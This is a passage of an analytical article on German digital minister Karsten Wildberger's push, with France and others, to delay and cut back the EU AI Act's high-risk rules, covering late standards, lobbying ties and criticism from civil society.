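# Karsten Wildberger and the delay of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules

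## The AI Act's deadlines and Germany's new digital ministry

Karsten Wildberger became Germany's first federal minister for digital affairs and state modernisation in May 2025 and soon backed giving companies more time to comply with the European Union's AI Act. By late October, the German government was asking the EU to delay the Act's high-risk rules by a year and to cut some of them back. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, by sixteen months for one group of AI systems and by a year for the other.

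The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its obligations were to start later, in stages.

### What the Act asks of a high-risk system

A company's duties under the Act depend on how much harm its AI system could cause. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk in its online guide *AI Act*. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next level is high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell and use only under strict duties. Most AI falls into the two lower levels, which carry light duties or none. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have their own rules and dates.

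An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as scoring exams and assessing loan applications. Annex I lists EU product laws, which in 2025 included those on toys and machines. AI counts as high-risk under Annex I when, for example, it is a safety component in a product that needs an outside safety check under one of those laws.

Software that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III, which, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". One of the European Commission's worked examples is a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description or past hiring data, and gives the recruiter a score or a "top 5" list. The Commission counts the tool as high-risk even though the recruiter can overrule it, because the ranking is the main input to the decision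 and could place candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities lower. A program that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, since it performs a narrow procedural task.

Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops the software and puts it on the market. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm CMS, begins with risk management. The provider must look for and reduce risks to applicants for as long as the ranking tool is in use. The training data must be relevant and representative, which is difficult if the tool learns from the past decisions of a firm that mostly hired men. The provider also has to write technical documentation before the first sale and build the tool so that it logs its own operation. According to Taylor Wessing, another law firm, those logs must be kept for at least six months. The tool also needs human oversight, which here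 means a recruiter who can understand a score and disregard it.

Before the tool goes on sale, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets all these requirements. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16* sets out, the provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

### The original calendar

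Article 113 of the Act fixed the dates. The original wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, gave this sequence:

| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, including the duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for Annex I systems |

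When Wildberger took office, the bans had been in force for three months, and the maker of the ranking tool had just under fifteen months left to comply with the high-risk rules.

### The standards that did not arrive

The Act states its requirements in general terms. For instance, it requires representative data but gives no test that developers can run. Harmonised standards are European technical standards meant to fill that gap by turning the legal requirements into specifications.

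According to the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, the process begins with a formal request from the Commission, which specifies the legal requirements that the standards should cover. For the AI Act, the request went to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies. It covered ten areas that closely follow the provider's duties, from risk management and data quality to human oversight and conformity assessment. The two organisations' joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts come from companies, universities and civil society, and must reach consensus. Commission officials attend as observers and flag problems, but do not write the text. The national bodies then put the drafts out for public comment. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a finished standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied,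 lists it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

Only that last step gives a standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. If the provider of the ranking tool follows a listed standard on data quality, the authorities must presume that the tool meets the Act's data requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. A provider with no standard to follow must work out from the text of the Act what counts as good enough data, and may learn years later that a regulator reads the text differently. The presumption applies only as far as the standard covers the requirement in question, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*.

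The Commission made its request on 22 May 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025, according to Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Parliament and Council had not yet agreed on the wording of the Act, so the committee started work on a law whose text could still change. On the day the Act entered into force, Brandstätter's *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says* (2024) reported that the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, now expected the standards at the end of 2025. By April 2025 the date had slipped again, to 2026, according to Euronews (2025), which gave the missed deadline as August 2025 rather than April. The standards would be many months late by either deadline.

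The standards bodies gave their own explanation for the delay in a September 2025 presentation to national officials, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025). They said that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that consensus among so many interests took time, and that the committee had attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard before. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, was blunter, describing heated disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance on the AI Standards Hub website.

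According to the same presentation, the Commission issued a new request in the second quarter of 2025 with a new deadline of August 2026, the month the Annex III duties were to begin. The committee projected its first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, and the Commission would still have to review them and list them in the Official Journal. So even if everything had gone to plan, the maker of the ranking tool would have had no time between receiving a usable standard and having to comply, and quite possibly would have had to comply before the standard was available.

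Two things eased this a little. The committee expected to release mature drafts for public comment by the end of 2025, and a company could have started work from those, at the risk of later changes. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC also adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the key standards (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

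### Complying without standards

The European Commission's *Article 43*, which covers conformity assessment, expressly allows a company to comply with the AI Act when no harmonised standard exists. The absence of standards does not change the procedure for the ranking tool. Providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring software, carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body. Without a standard, though, they lose the presumption of conformity and much of their certainty about whether they have done enough.

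The gap affects some other companies more severely. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may assess themselves if they have applied harmonised standards. If neither these standards nor an official substitute exists, they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to certify products. Makers of Annex I products can face a similar problem. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has followed every relevant standard. If the product contains high-risk AI, however, Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer has also followed standards, or an official substitute, covering all of the AI Act's requirements. Until those exist, the manufacturer has to pay for an outside assessment it could otherwise avoid.

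The Commission can itself adopt common specifications as a substitute for late standards. These carry the same presumption of conformity, under the text of Article 41 that SpringLex (2024) reproduces, so postponing the rules was not the only possible response. In April 2025 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies if the delay in the standards caused problems.

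The case for more time therefore rests mainly on cost and legal certainty. Parliament and Council argued it on those grounds when they eventually changed the dates. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons, they cited the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. They wrote that these delays created a risk of significantly higher implementation costs. They did not argue in the recitals that compliance without standards was legally impossible.

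### Who can move the dates

The dates are written into the Act, so only another EU law can change them. The Commission must propose that law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, must then both adopt the same text.

This can be slow. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position on the original Act in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. The two reached an informal deal that December, and Parliament gave its final approval in March 2024 and the Council in May. The process took about seventeen months from the Council's first position to its last vote. In May 2025, fewer than fifteen months remained before the Annex III duties were due to begin. Anyone who wanted to postpone them, or "stop the clock" as it is called in Brussels, needed the Commission to act soon and the other two institutions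 to work faster than they had the first time.

A German minister has a formal role in this procedure only in the Council, where he represents one of 27 governments. He can urge the Commission to make a proposal, but he cannot make one himself, and he has no vote in the European Parliament. Germany also could not give its companies a delay through national law. Its implementing act, which names the authorities and procedures for enforcing the AI Act, cannot override a date in an EU regulation.

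### The ministry and the minister

Friedrich Merz of the conservative Christian Democratic Union (CDU) created the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS) by decree on 6 May 2025, the day he became chancellor. He had promised a digital ministry in the election campaign, and he gave it responsibilities from several other ministries and the chancellery. Digital policy had previously shared a ministry with transport. Much of the federal administration also now needed the new ministry's approval for major IT spending.

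Wildberger came to the ministry from business. He has a doctorate in physics and spent five years at the Boston Consulting Group, according to BDI's *Karsten Wildberger*, a CV on the website of Germany's main industry federation. He then held management posts at Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, and later board positions at the Australian telecoms company Telstra and the energy group E.ON. From 2021 he ran Ceconomy, the parent company of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn, which he left to join the government. He joined the CDU only in May 2025 and had never held political office before becoming minister, as DW's *Germany* (2025) noted.

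He did have some experience of lobbying, though. An April 2025 entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), names him among the people who directly represented MediaMarktSaturn's interests. It also lists the company as a member of the digital industry association Bitkom and the Economic Council of the CDU (Wirtschaftsrat der CDU), a business lobby group with close ties to the party. Wildberger was one of the council's vice presidents. The council had wanted a digital ministry too, and later wrote that the government had founded the BMDS on its recommendation.

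LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, criticised Wildberger's prominent role in the Economic Council. It wanted political office kept clearly separate from lobbying functions, even honorary ones, and complained that through two other CDU ministers, Katherina Reiche and Patrick Schnieder, the council was now "even sitting at the cabinet table". heise online's *New Digital Minister*, which reported the criticism, added that MediaMarktSaturn was among the council's main sponsors. The week after taking office, Wildberger handed the vice presidency to Thomas Saueressig, a board member of the software company SAP, but he kept a seat on the executive committee, which only partly met LobbyControl's demand. heise online reported no reply from him to the criticism.

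German ministers may not hold a second job, even an unpaid one, DW reported, but that leaves open whether a seat on an association's committee counts as a job. Norman Loeckel of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency Germany told DW that a minister with expertise from outside politics could be better than a member of parliament without any, but that Germany had no effective rules for the conflicts of interest that might follow. LobbyControl's complaint was about Wildberger's position and is not evidence that the Economic Council shaped his view of the AI Act. The council did give him an early platform for that view when he spoke at its annual meeting in Berlin the day after he stepped down as vice president. The AI Act was one of his subjects.

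## May to September 2025: first calls for more time

### From innovation-friendly rules to more time

In a speech to the Economic Council on 13 May, Wildberger said that data protection and AI regulation should "not become a brake on innovation", heise online reported. He did not ask for a delay, but promised to look into the AI Act quickly with his European colleagues and find out how Germany could implement it in the most innovation-friendly way. Germany could do much of that without moving any deadline, for instance by choosing an approachable regulator.

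He had just attended a conference of the German states' digital ministers in Ingelheim, where the states took a similar position. The Digitalministerkonferenz's *KI-Plan für Deutschland* (2025), a resolution on a Bavarian motion, asked the federal government to pursue simplifications of the AI Act in the Council, with lighter duties for small companies and start-ups, but did not ask for a delay. It also called for a German implementing act as soon as possible.

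On 27 May, the German news service Table.Briefings reported that Wildberger was calling for more time for companies to implement the Act and considered some of its provisions already outdated. He was appearing that week at re:publica, a large conference on digital society in Berlin. The call for more time is the reporter's paraphrase, as is the "implementation pause" in the headline. Table.Briefings quoted him directly only on the national law, on which he wanted to "take a lean approach" and go to the cabinet "as soon as possible".

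Giving companies more time is reasonably compatible with passing a national law quickly, because a company that knows early which authority will supervise it can use the extra months to ask questions. But Germany was asking for more time before it had set up its own enforcement of the AI Act.

There is some evidence that others in Berlin already wanted a broader pause. An undated item, osna.fm's *AI Regulation Delay Looming for Europe*, summarises a report in the business daily Handelsblatt, whose government sources said the coalition was seeking a moratorium on implementing the Act. The sources pointed to the missing Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose AI models. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, so the report probably predates it. This evidence is second-hand, and the summary names no minister and gives no length for the moratorium.

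### The Luxembourg meeting

When the EU's telecommunications ministers met in Luxembourg on 6 June, postponement was already under discussion. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had drafted proposals for digital reform that included pausing the deadlines for parts of the AI Act. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU had recently done the same with its sustainability rules for companies. On the day of the meeting, Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that Poland would formally propose the pause there, and they strongly supported it.

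Wildberger told the meeting that Germany was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines", Table.Briefings reported. He gave the late standards as the reason. The outlet's headline used the phrase "stop the clock", but neither its article nor heise online's account of the meeting, *AI Regulation*, quoted him using it.

Wildberger was more cautious in Luxembourg than in the May report. He said the government was "very open to reviewing" an extension, but he did not yet ask for one or say how long it should be or which duties it should cover. This may be partly because he was speaking for Germany in Luxembourg, whereas in May he was talking to a journalist about what companies needed.

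Wildberger had to persuade Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, since only the Commission could propose a change. She objected to the discussion itself, saying it "has already created much uncertainty" and had made companies less willing to engage with the process, Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. A company that expects the deadline to move has a reason to put off spending money on compliance. If enough companies do so, few are ready when the date approaches, and the case for moving it grows.

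In the same meeting, however, she said that the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if standards and guidelines were not ready in time. This weakened her objection, because by June 2025 the standards had already slipped to 2026 and companies could see that her condition might well be met.

According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, companies were in regulatory limbo by August, with a decision on the high-risk rules expected no earlier than September. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, held a round table in September with NGOs, regulators and several member states. It warned afterwards of a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause leads member states to put off appointing their authorities (Stieffatre, *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory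 pause*).

Some of the criticism came from Wildberger's own party. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of CDU MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. Even so, Zenner thought regulators should now implement the Act as best they could. He thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans at "just a little bit of opposition". He also pointed out that changing a date would take less time than revising the Act's substance, which mattered because the August 2026 deadline was fourteen months away.

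### The missing-standards argument

Wildberger's case in Luxembourg can be set out in four steps:

1. Companies need harmonised standards to apply the Act's general requirements.
2. The standards will not be ready when the high-risk duties begin.
3. Without the standards, companies cannot properly comply.
4. The duties should therefore begin later.

The second step was the strongest, since even the standards committee's own timetable left companies no time to prepare. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, based its joint letter *Help Europe Lead in AI* on the same mismatch, and the letter's web page showed one countdown to the obligations and another to the standards. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a paper from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, also found that standards and guidelines were progressing slowly, and that many member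 states were late in setting up their enforcement authorities, for which companies were not to blame.

The third step is overstated if taken literally. Table.Briefings summarised the position as a lack of "a critical prerequisite for businesses to comply", but companies can comply without standards. For most of them, the argument is about cost and legal certainty. Those are respectable reasons for a delay, but they have to be weighed against what people lose while the protections are not in force, a comparison that would hardly matter if compliance were impossible.

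The last step also needs more support, since the Commission could have adopted common specifications instead. Late standards justify only a limited delay, and only for the duties that depend on them. If the first standards had arrived at the end of 2026, postponing the Annex III duties by one year would have left companies about seven months to apply them, and postponing by two years about nineteen. One could argue for either. But late standards are no reason to delay the rules for general-purpose models, which relied on the Code of Practice, or to remove any duty. Wildberger also complained in May that parts of the Act were outdated, which would have needed a separate argument.

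In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), civil-society groups called the demand for a delay "especially regrettable" because, they said, industry was mainly responsible for the late standards. If that is right, some companies were asking for more time because of a delay they had helped to cause, and granting it would reward them. The standards bodies put more of the blame on technical complexity and inexperienced experts. "Industry" also includes start-ups with nobody on the standards committee, which have no specification to work from regardless of who held up the drafting.

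### What the allies wanted

Many people called for a pause in 2025, but they wanted to pause different things:

| Who | When | How long | What would be paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildberger | June | No length given | AI Act deadlines, because of the late standards |
| Czech government | June | Two years | Parts of the AI Act not yet in force |
| Danish government | June | No length given | New digital rules in general |
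| European companies | July | Two years | Duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models |
| Bavarian government | October | Until the Act's main defects are fixed | The AI Act |
| Danish government | October | No length given | AI Act duties that lack standards |

The Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, made the most concrete proposal in Luxembourg. According to Andrews, he wanted two more years for all parts of the Act not yet in place, while heise online reported that the proposal covered only some of them. Kavalírek argued that the Act's scale and complexity required more time, especially for the private sector, a reason that did not depend on standards being late.

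Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called in Luxembourg for a general moratorium on new digital rules and a reform of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Heise online noted that this went much further than Wildberger's position. A freeze on new rules would not by itself have changed any dates in the AI Act, however, because the Act was already law. By 10 October, Olsen was making the missing-standards argument bluntly. "If they can't comply, what's the point? It's our fault if we're not ready", she told Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. Her support counted for more because Denmark had taken over the chair of the Council in July.

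In the same article, Stieffatre named Denmark, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as supporters of a pause, but not Germany. The list may have been incomplete, or people in Brussels may not have taken Germany's openness in June as a request.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first EU leader to call for a formal pause, according to *The Washington Effect*, an article from the transatlantic think tank CEPA. Spain supported simplification but not a delay. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks", its digital minister, Óscar López Águeda, said in Luxembourg.

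#### The companies' letter

On 3 July, leaders from 46 European companies and associations asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". They included managers from Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and the French AI developer Mistral, as reported in heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, organised the request, and the list of signatories on its website later grew to 58.

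The companies wanted the two-year delay so that they could implement the rules at a reasonable pace, which matches Wildberger's reason in Luxembourg, and to allow "further simplification of the new rules". The second purpose implies that there would also be time to change the law before companies had to follow it. The companies also wanted to postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to apply in less than a month.

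The Commission turned them down the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, quoted in The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). But heise online had reported that Virkkunen would decide by the end of August whether to postpone, and would consider it only if the Code of Practice was not ready in time. The Code appeared a week after the letter, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. That left the high-risk rules as the main target for anyone who still wanted a delay.

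#### Bavaria's claim to have been first

Fabian Mehring, Bavaria's digital minister, said he had been the first in Germany to publicly demand the postponement, in May 2025, when people at best smiled at the idea. He made the claim in Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Moratorium für den AI Act in greifbarer Nähe* (2026), a press release of 6 May 2026. According to the release, he later took the demand to the digital ministers' conference and won Wildberger, the federal digital minister, as a strong partner.

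heise online presented Wildberger differently in June 2025, as one of several ministers in Luxembourg reacting to the late standards, and did not mention Mehring. The two accounts are compatible, since heise online was covering a single meeting. Still, the claim to have been first rests on Mehring's own word. The ministers' resolution of mid-May, which Bavaria had proposed, contained no moratorium, although Mehring could have made the demand elsewhere that month. Wildberger was calling for more time by 27 May, so if Mehring was first, it was by less than four weeks.

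Bavaria's demand is better documented from the autumn onward. By early October its cabinet had backed a moratorium. The state then sent a motion to the Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's state governments, with a letter dated 7 October that the Bundesrat (2025) published. In Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Bayern fordert Moratorium bei EU-KI-Regelung* (2025), Bavaria complained that unclear, duplicated and contradictory requirements led companies to run extensive checks just to be safe. It wanted the Act suspended until these defects were fixed, and it wanted security authorities largely exempted.

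Such a suspension would have had no set end date, because governments could argue for years about whether the defects had been fixed. Some of the member states at CDT Europe's round table also wanted to suspend the high-risk duties, but insisted that any pause be "limited and targeted, as opposed to open-ended". Wildberger's stated reason fits their approach better than Bavaria's, since late standards eventually arrive.

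### The letters against a delay

Opponents of a delay responded to the companies within a week. On 9 July, 52 organisations, academics and other experts wrote to Virkkunen and two other commissioners, according to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025). EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, drafted the letter with CDT Europe, the consumer organisation BEUC and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). Access Now, another digital rights group, also signed.

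The signatories argued that a delay would undermine key accountability mechanisms, Euronews reported. They opposed reopening the text as firmly as they opposed moving the dates, perhaps because, as the companies' letter suggests, those who wanted fewer duties could try to add their cuts to any proposal to amend the Act. The signatories also complained that the Commission had not yet set up the Advisory Forum, through which the Act gives civil society a formal say in its implementation.

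On 23 September, 31 NGOs, including EDRi and the free-expression group Article 19, wrote to Virkkunen again, as reported in Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*. They argued that further delay would weaken people's rights and the EU's credibility as a supporter of "rights-respecting AI regulation", according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. Civil-society groups also pressed national governments in epicenter.works' *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*, a letter to Virkkunen and the EU's heads of state and government. They warned that missing national laws were creating gaps in enforcement and legal certainty. In May, Wildberger had promised such a law for Germany.

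### From openness to a request

On 10 July, the day after EDRi and its allies had written to the Commission, Wildberger spoke in the Bundestag on the 2025 budget. AI was the second of his six priorities. In the published text, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger, zum Haushaltsgesetz* (2025), he called for a better balance between minimising risk and encouraging innovation. He also said that the EU's legal framework had to provide clarity and that "bureaucratic concrete" had to become a thing of the past. He did not take up either side's letter, mention the AI Act by name or ask for a delay.

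In an interview with heise online on 11 September, he looked to the simplification law that the Commission planned for the autumn. He found it incomprehensible that Europe burdened young companies with so many rules before they had built a product, according to heise online's *Federal Digital Minister*. His main example was data protection. He complained that German medical researchers had to fly to the United States to train algorithms on German data. Asked in effect whether looser rules would leave people less protected, he called privacy "sacrosanct" and said that his proposals would not infringe fundamental rights. heise online's article does not mention a delay to the AI Act.

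On 16 September, Mario Draghi called for a pause while the EU assessed the AI rules' drawbacks, Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*. The former Italian prime minister's 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda. A week later, Virkkunen was still pressing the standards bodies to finish and opposed a delay, although the Commission was considering proposing one in November or December, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

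To request a delay, Germany had to specify its length and which duties to postpone, and by the end of September Wildberger had publicly specified neither. In early October, Bavaria was still urging the federal government to obtain a suspension in Brussels. The earliest known mention of a one-year delay is in *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report of 29 October on a draft paper from Wildberger's ministry. It is not publicly known when the ministry decided on one year, or why it didn't choose the two years that the Czech government and the companies wanted.

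## October and November 2025: the request for one year

The Commission planned to present its simplification proposals on 19 November. About a month earlier, Wildberger went to Brussels to press for bold proposals. He met Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, according to Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2025). An omnibus is an EU proposal that amends several laws at once, and the AI Act was among the laws this one might amend.

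### The ministry's draft and the government's paper

On 29 October, Bertuzzi described the digital ministry's paper as a draft. The next day, Table.Media wrote of a position paper from the German government. A ministry can draft a paper on its own, but it needs the agreement of the other ministries before it can speak for Germany. Heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reported that the ministries had held intensive talks for weeks, but did not name the ministries involved or the points in dispute.

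In comments included in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Germany said the paper had reached Brussels on 23 October, before either report. Bertuzzi may therefore have seen an earlier version, or the final text with an old label.

Five of the six requests in Bertuzzi's summary also appear in heise online's account of the government paper. The sixth was to let the bodies that already certify products assess the AI in them. The federal government later told the Bundesrat that it had pressed for something similar, with conformity checks following each sector's existing procedures (Bundesregierung, 2026). Wildberger's ministry seems to have kept most of its requests, although it may have dropped others before anyone outside saw them.

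heise online credited Wildberger with having first proposed the delay several months earlier. That is generous, since in June he had only been open to reviewing an extension and had named no length. By 23 October, the request had a length and the whole government behind it.

### What Germany asked for

The paper ran to more than ten pages and also covered data law, but its list of changes to the AI Act was particularly long.

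Its most important request was to delay the high-risk rules by one year for both annexes. heise online gave the new date as 2027 instead of 2026, which fits only Annex III. The Annex I duties were not due until August 2027, so an extra year would move them to August 2028.

A delay also affects products that companies sell in the meantime. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect must comply only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) If the cut-off for this exemption moved with the start date, a company could launch a ranking tool in the spring of 2027 and keep the same version in use for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

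Germany also proposed extending the Act's research exemption to real-world use. The existing exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company that wants to try its ranking tool on real applicants outside a regulator's test programme needs an approved plan and, as a rule, the applicants' informed consent. heise online objected that training an AI model is always research and development, and that companies can use the exemption as well as universities, so the change could hollow out the Act completely. The effect would depend on the wording. If the exemption ended at the first sale, the main duties would remain, but a company could call a long trial on thousands of applicants a test.

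Article 63 lets microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and under €2 million in turnover, meet some requirements in a simplified way. Germany wanted to extend this to all small and medium-sized firms, with up to 249 employees and €50 million in turnover. heise online calculated that 99 percent of EU companies would then be exempt from many of the Act's obligations. That conclusion goes too far, because Article 63 simplifies only parts of the quality management system, the written procedures a provider uses to make sure it follows the rules. It expressly leaves the duties on risk management, data and human oversight in place. The 99 percent also refers to companies in general, few of which develop high-risk AI. heise online's stronger objection is that headcount and turnover are poor indicators of how much harm software can do. A firm of twelve people, for example, could sell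 a tool that sorts a million job applications.

Germany also wanted the Act to look beyond computing power when identifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, a category separate from high-risk systems. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that critics had attacked from the start. The Commission can already add models below the threshold on other grounds, such as their number of users, and developers above it can argue that their model poses no systemic risk. Without knowing the proposed criteria, one cannot tell whether Germany's change would have covered more models or fewer.

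Germany also asked for consistent definitions across EU laws. It cited the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Makers of AI-controlled machines have to follow both, but the two laws differ on terms such as placing a product on the market.

Only the first of these requests follows from the missing standards. The others would have changed the Act permanently, even for companies that had a full set of standards. EDRi and its allies had feared this combination in July.

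### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The most contentious cut was Article 27, which requires some users of high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on people's rights before first using them. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must set out how they will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain, and then normally notify the supervisory authority of the results. A city council that bought the ranking tool would have to do this, but an ordinary private employer would not.

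Germany wanted to remove the Article 27 assessment without replacing it. heise online expected a dispute, because the danger of AI picking up discrimination from its training data had been a major concern when the EU wrote the Act. The developer would still have had to check its data for bias. But the council knows who applies for jobs in its city and how it uses the scores, which the developer may not know, and Article 27 requires the council to consider both together.

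In September, Wildberger had said that his proposals would not infringe fundamental rights. His deputy Thomas Jarzombek sent the government's reply to the Bundesrat in April 2026. On Article 27, the government wrote that it now considered the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR sufficient, and pointed out that the European Parliament had come to essentially the same view.

The two checks overlap. An organisation must carry out the GDPR assessment when its use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, which would normally cover a council that ranks job applicants. Article 27 already allows the council to build on that assessment. But under the GDPR the council must consult the authority only if a high risk remains after its precautions, and it need not plan for complaints. The overlap is a good reason to merge the two checks into one form,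 but it gives weaker support to the government's assurance, in the same reply, that it wanted to simplify the Act without reducing its level of protection.

### France joins the request

The Franco-German position grew out of a joint cabinet meeting on 29 August 2025. The two governments announced a summit on digital sovereignty there, according to the German Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025). Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference* reported that they also planned a joint proposal to the Commission for simpler EU rules on AI, cybersecurity and data. Shortly before the summit, the two governments still had major differences on digital law, according to Agence Europe's *Paris and Berlin want to work together*, but a request for postponement was first on their common list.

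The summit took place in Berlin on 18 November, the day before the Commission was due to present its plans. *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported that Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI and digital affairs, announced there that both governments supported a one-year delay of the high-risk rules. This gave Germany the support of the EU's second-largest economy. CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* reported that the Netherlands, like Spain, still argued that a delay would weaken the safeguards before they could work.

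Le Hénanff's reasons had more to do with competition than with standards. Armangau and Genovese (2025) report in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* that she said the Act came with too many uncertainties, which slowed innovation while the United States and China led the race. A delay would reduce that uncertainty only if somebody used the time to clarify the rules.

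Merz and Macron arrived in the afternoon. Merz called for "a radical simplification of our regulatory practices", and Macron said, "We have to innovate before regulating", according to AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025). Collymore reported in *Macron and Merz are calling for a 12-month delay* that Macron also announced the joint call for a one-year delay and wanted Europe to use the time to speed up innovation.

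Germany and France agreed more on the delay than on regulation in general. In his opening speech, Wildberger complained that European rules were too complicated and called AI Europe's chance for a "digital comeback". Roland Lescure, the French economy minister, put more emphasis on enforcing EU law against large platforms and giving European suppliers preference in public contracts, according to heise online's *European Digital Summit*.

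Critics of deregulation had little time on stage. Aline Blankertz, an economist at the anti-monopoly group Rebalance Now, counted two short contributions from civil society, both at the end of a panel on another subject. Blankertz (2025) wrote in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage* that the programme left no room for disagreement. The omnibus panel consisted of Wildberger, Le Hénanff, Virkkunen and Oliver Grün, president of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, according to BMDS's *The Digital Omnibus*. Grün's organisation had already campaigned over the late standards.

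### Building first and checking afterwards

At the summit, Wildberger gave a reason for the delay that he had not used in Luxembourg. He said the world was moving so fast that Europe had to "continuously rework the rules". This is not a reason to choose one year over any other period, because technology will keep changing.

He also said he preferred a "learn-by-mistakes" approach rather than ruling out every risk in advance. Armangau and Genovese quoted him as saying, "Let's first build the products, and then take very seriously how these products work." He added that this meant making sure the products were safe.

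If Wildberger only meant that developers should be free to build before anyone inspects their work, the AI Act already allows that. A company can develop a ranking tool without permission and needs a conformity assessment only before selling it. If he meant that companies should sell first and check later, he was arguing against the basic design of the high-risk rules. A delay would not give him what he wanted, because the checks before sale would return when it ended.

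His phrase suggests the second meaning, since a company learns little about real mistakes from a product that nobody uses yet. This view has some merit, because a tool that ranks office workers sensibly may do badly when a hospital uses it to hire nurses, and the developer may learn this only from the hospital. The check before sale is also less strict than it sounds, because most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves.

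But the Act also provides for learning from use, since providers must monitor high-risk systems after selling them and report serious incidents. Before the sale, they only have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level, not eliminate them. Dropping the check before sale would therefore teach companies little that they could not learn anyway, and more of their mistakes would harm other people. An AI-controlled machine could injure someone. An applicant whom the tool wrongly puts at the bottom of the list will probably never find out, so the company may not hear of the mistake it is supposed to learn from.

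### The Commission's proposal

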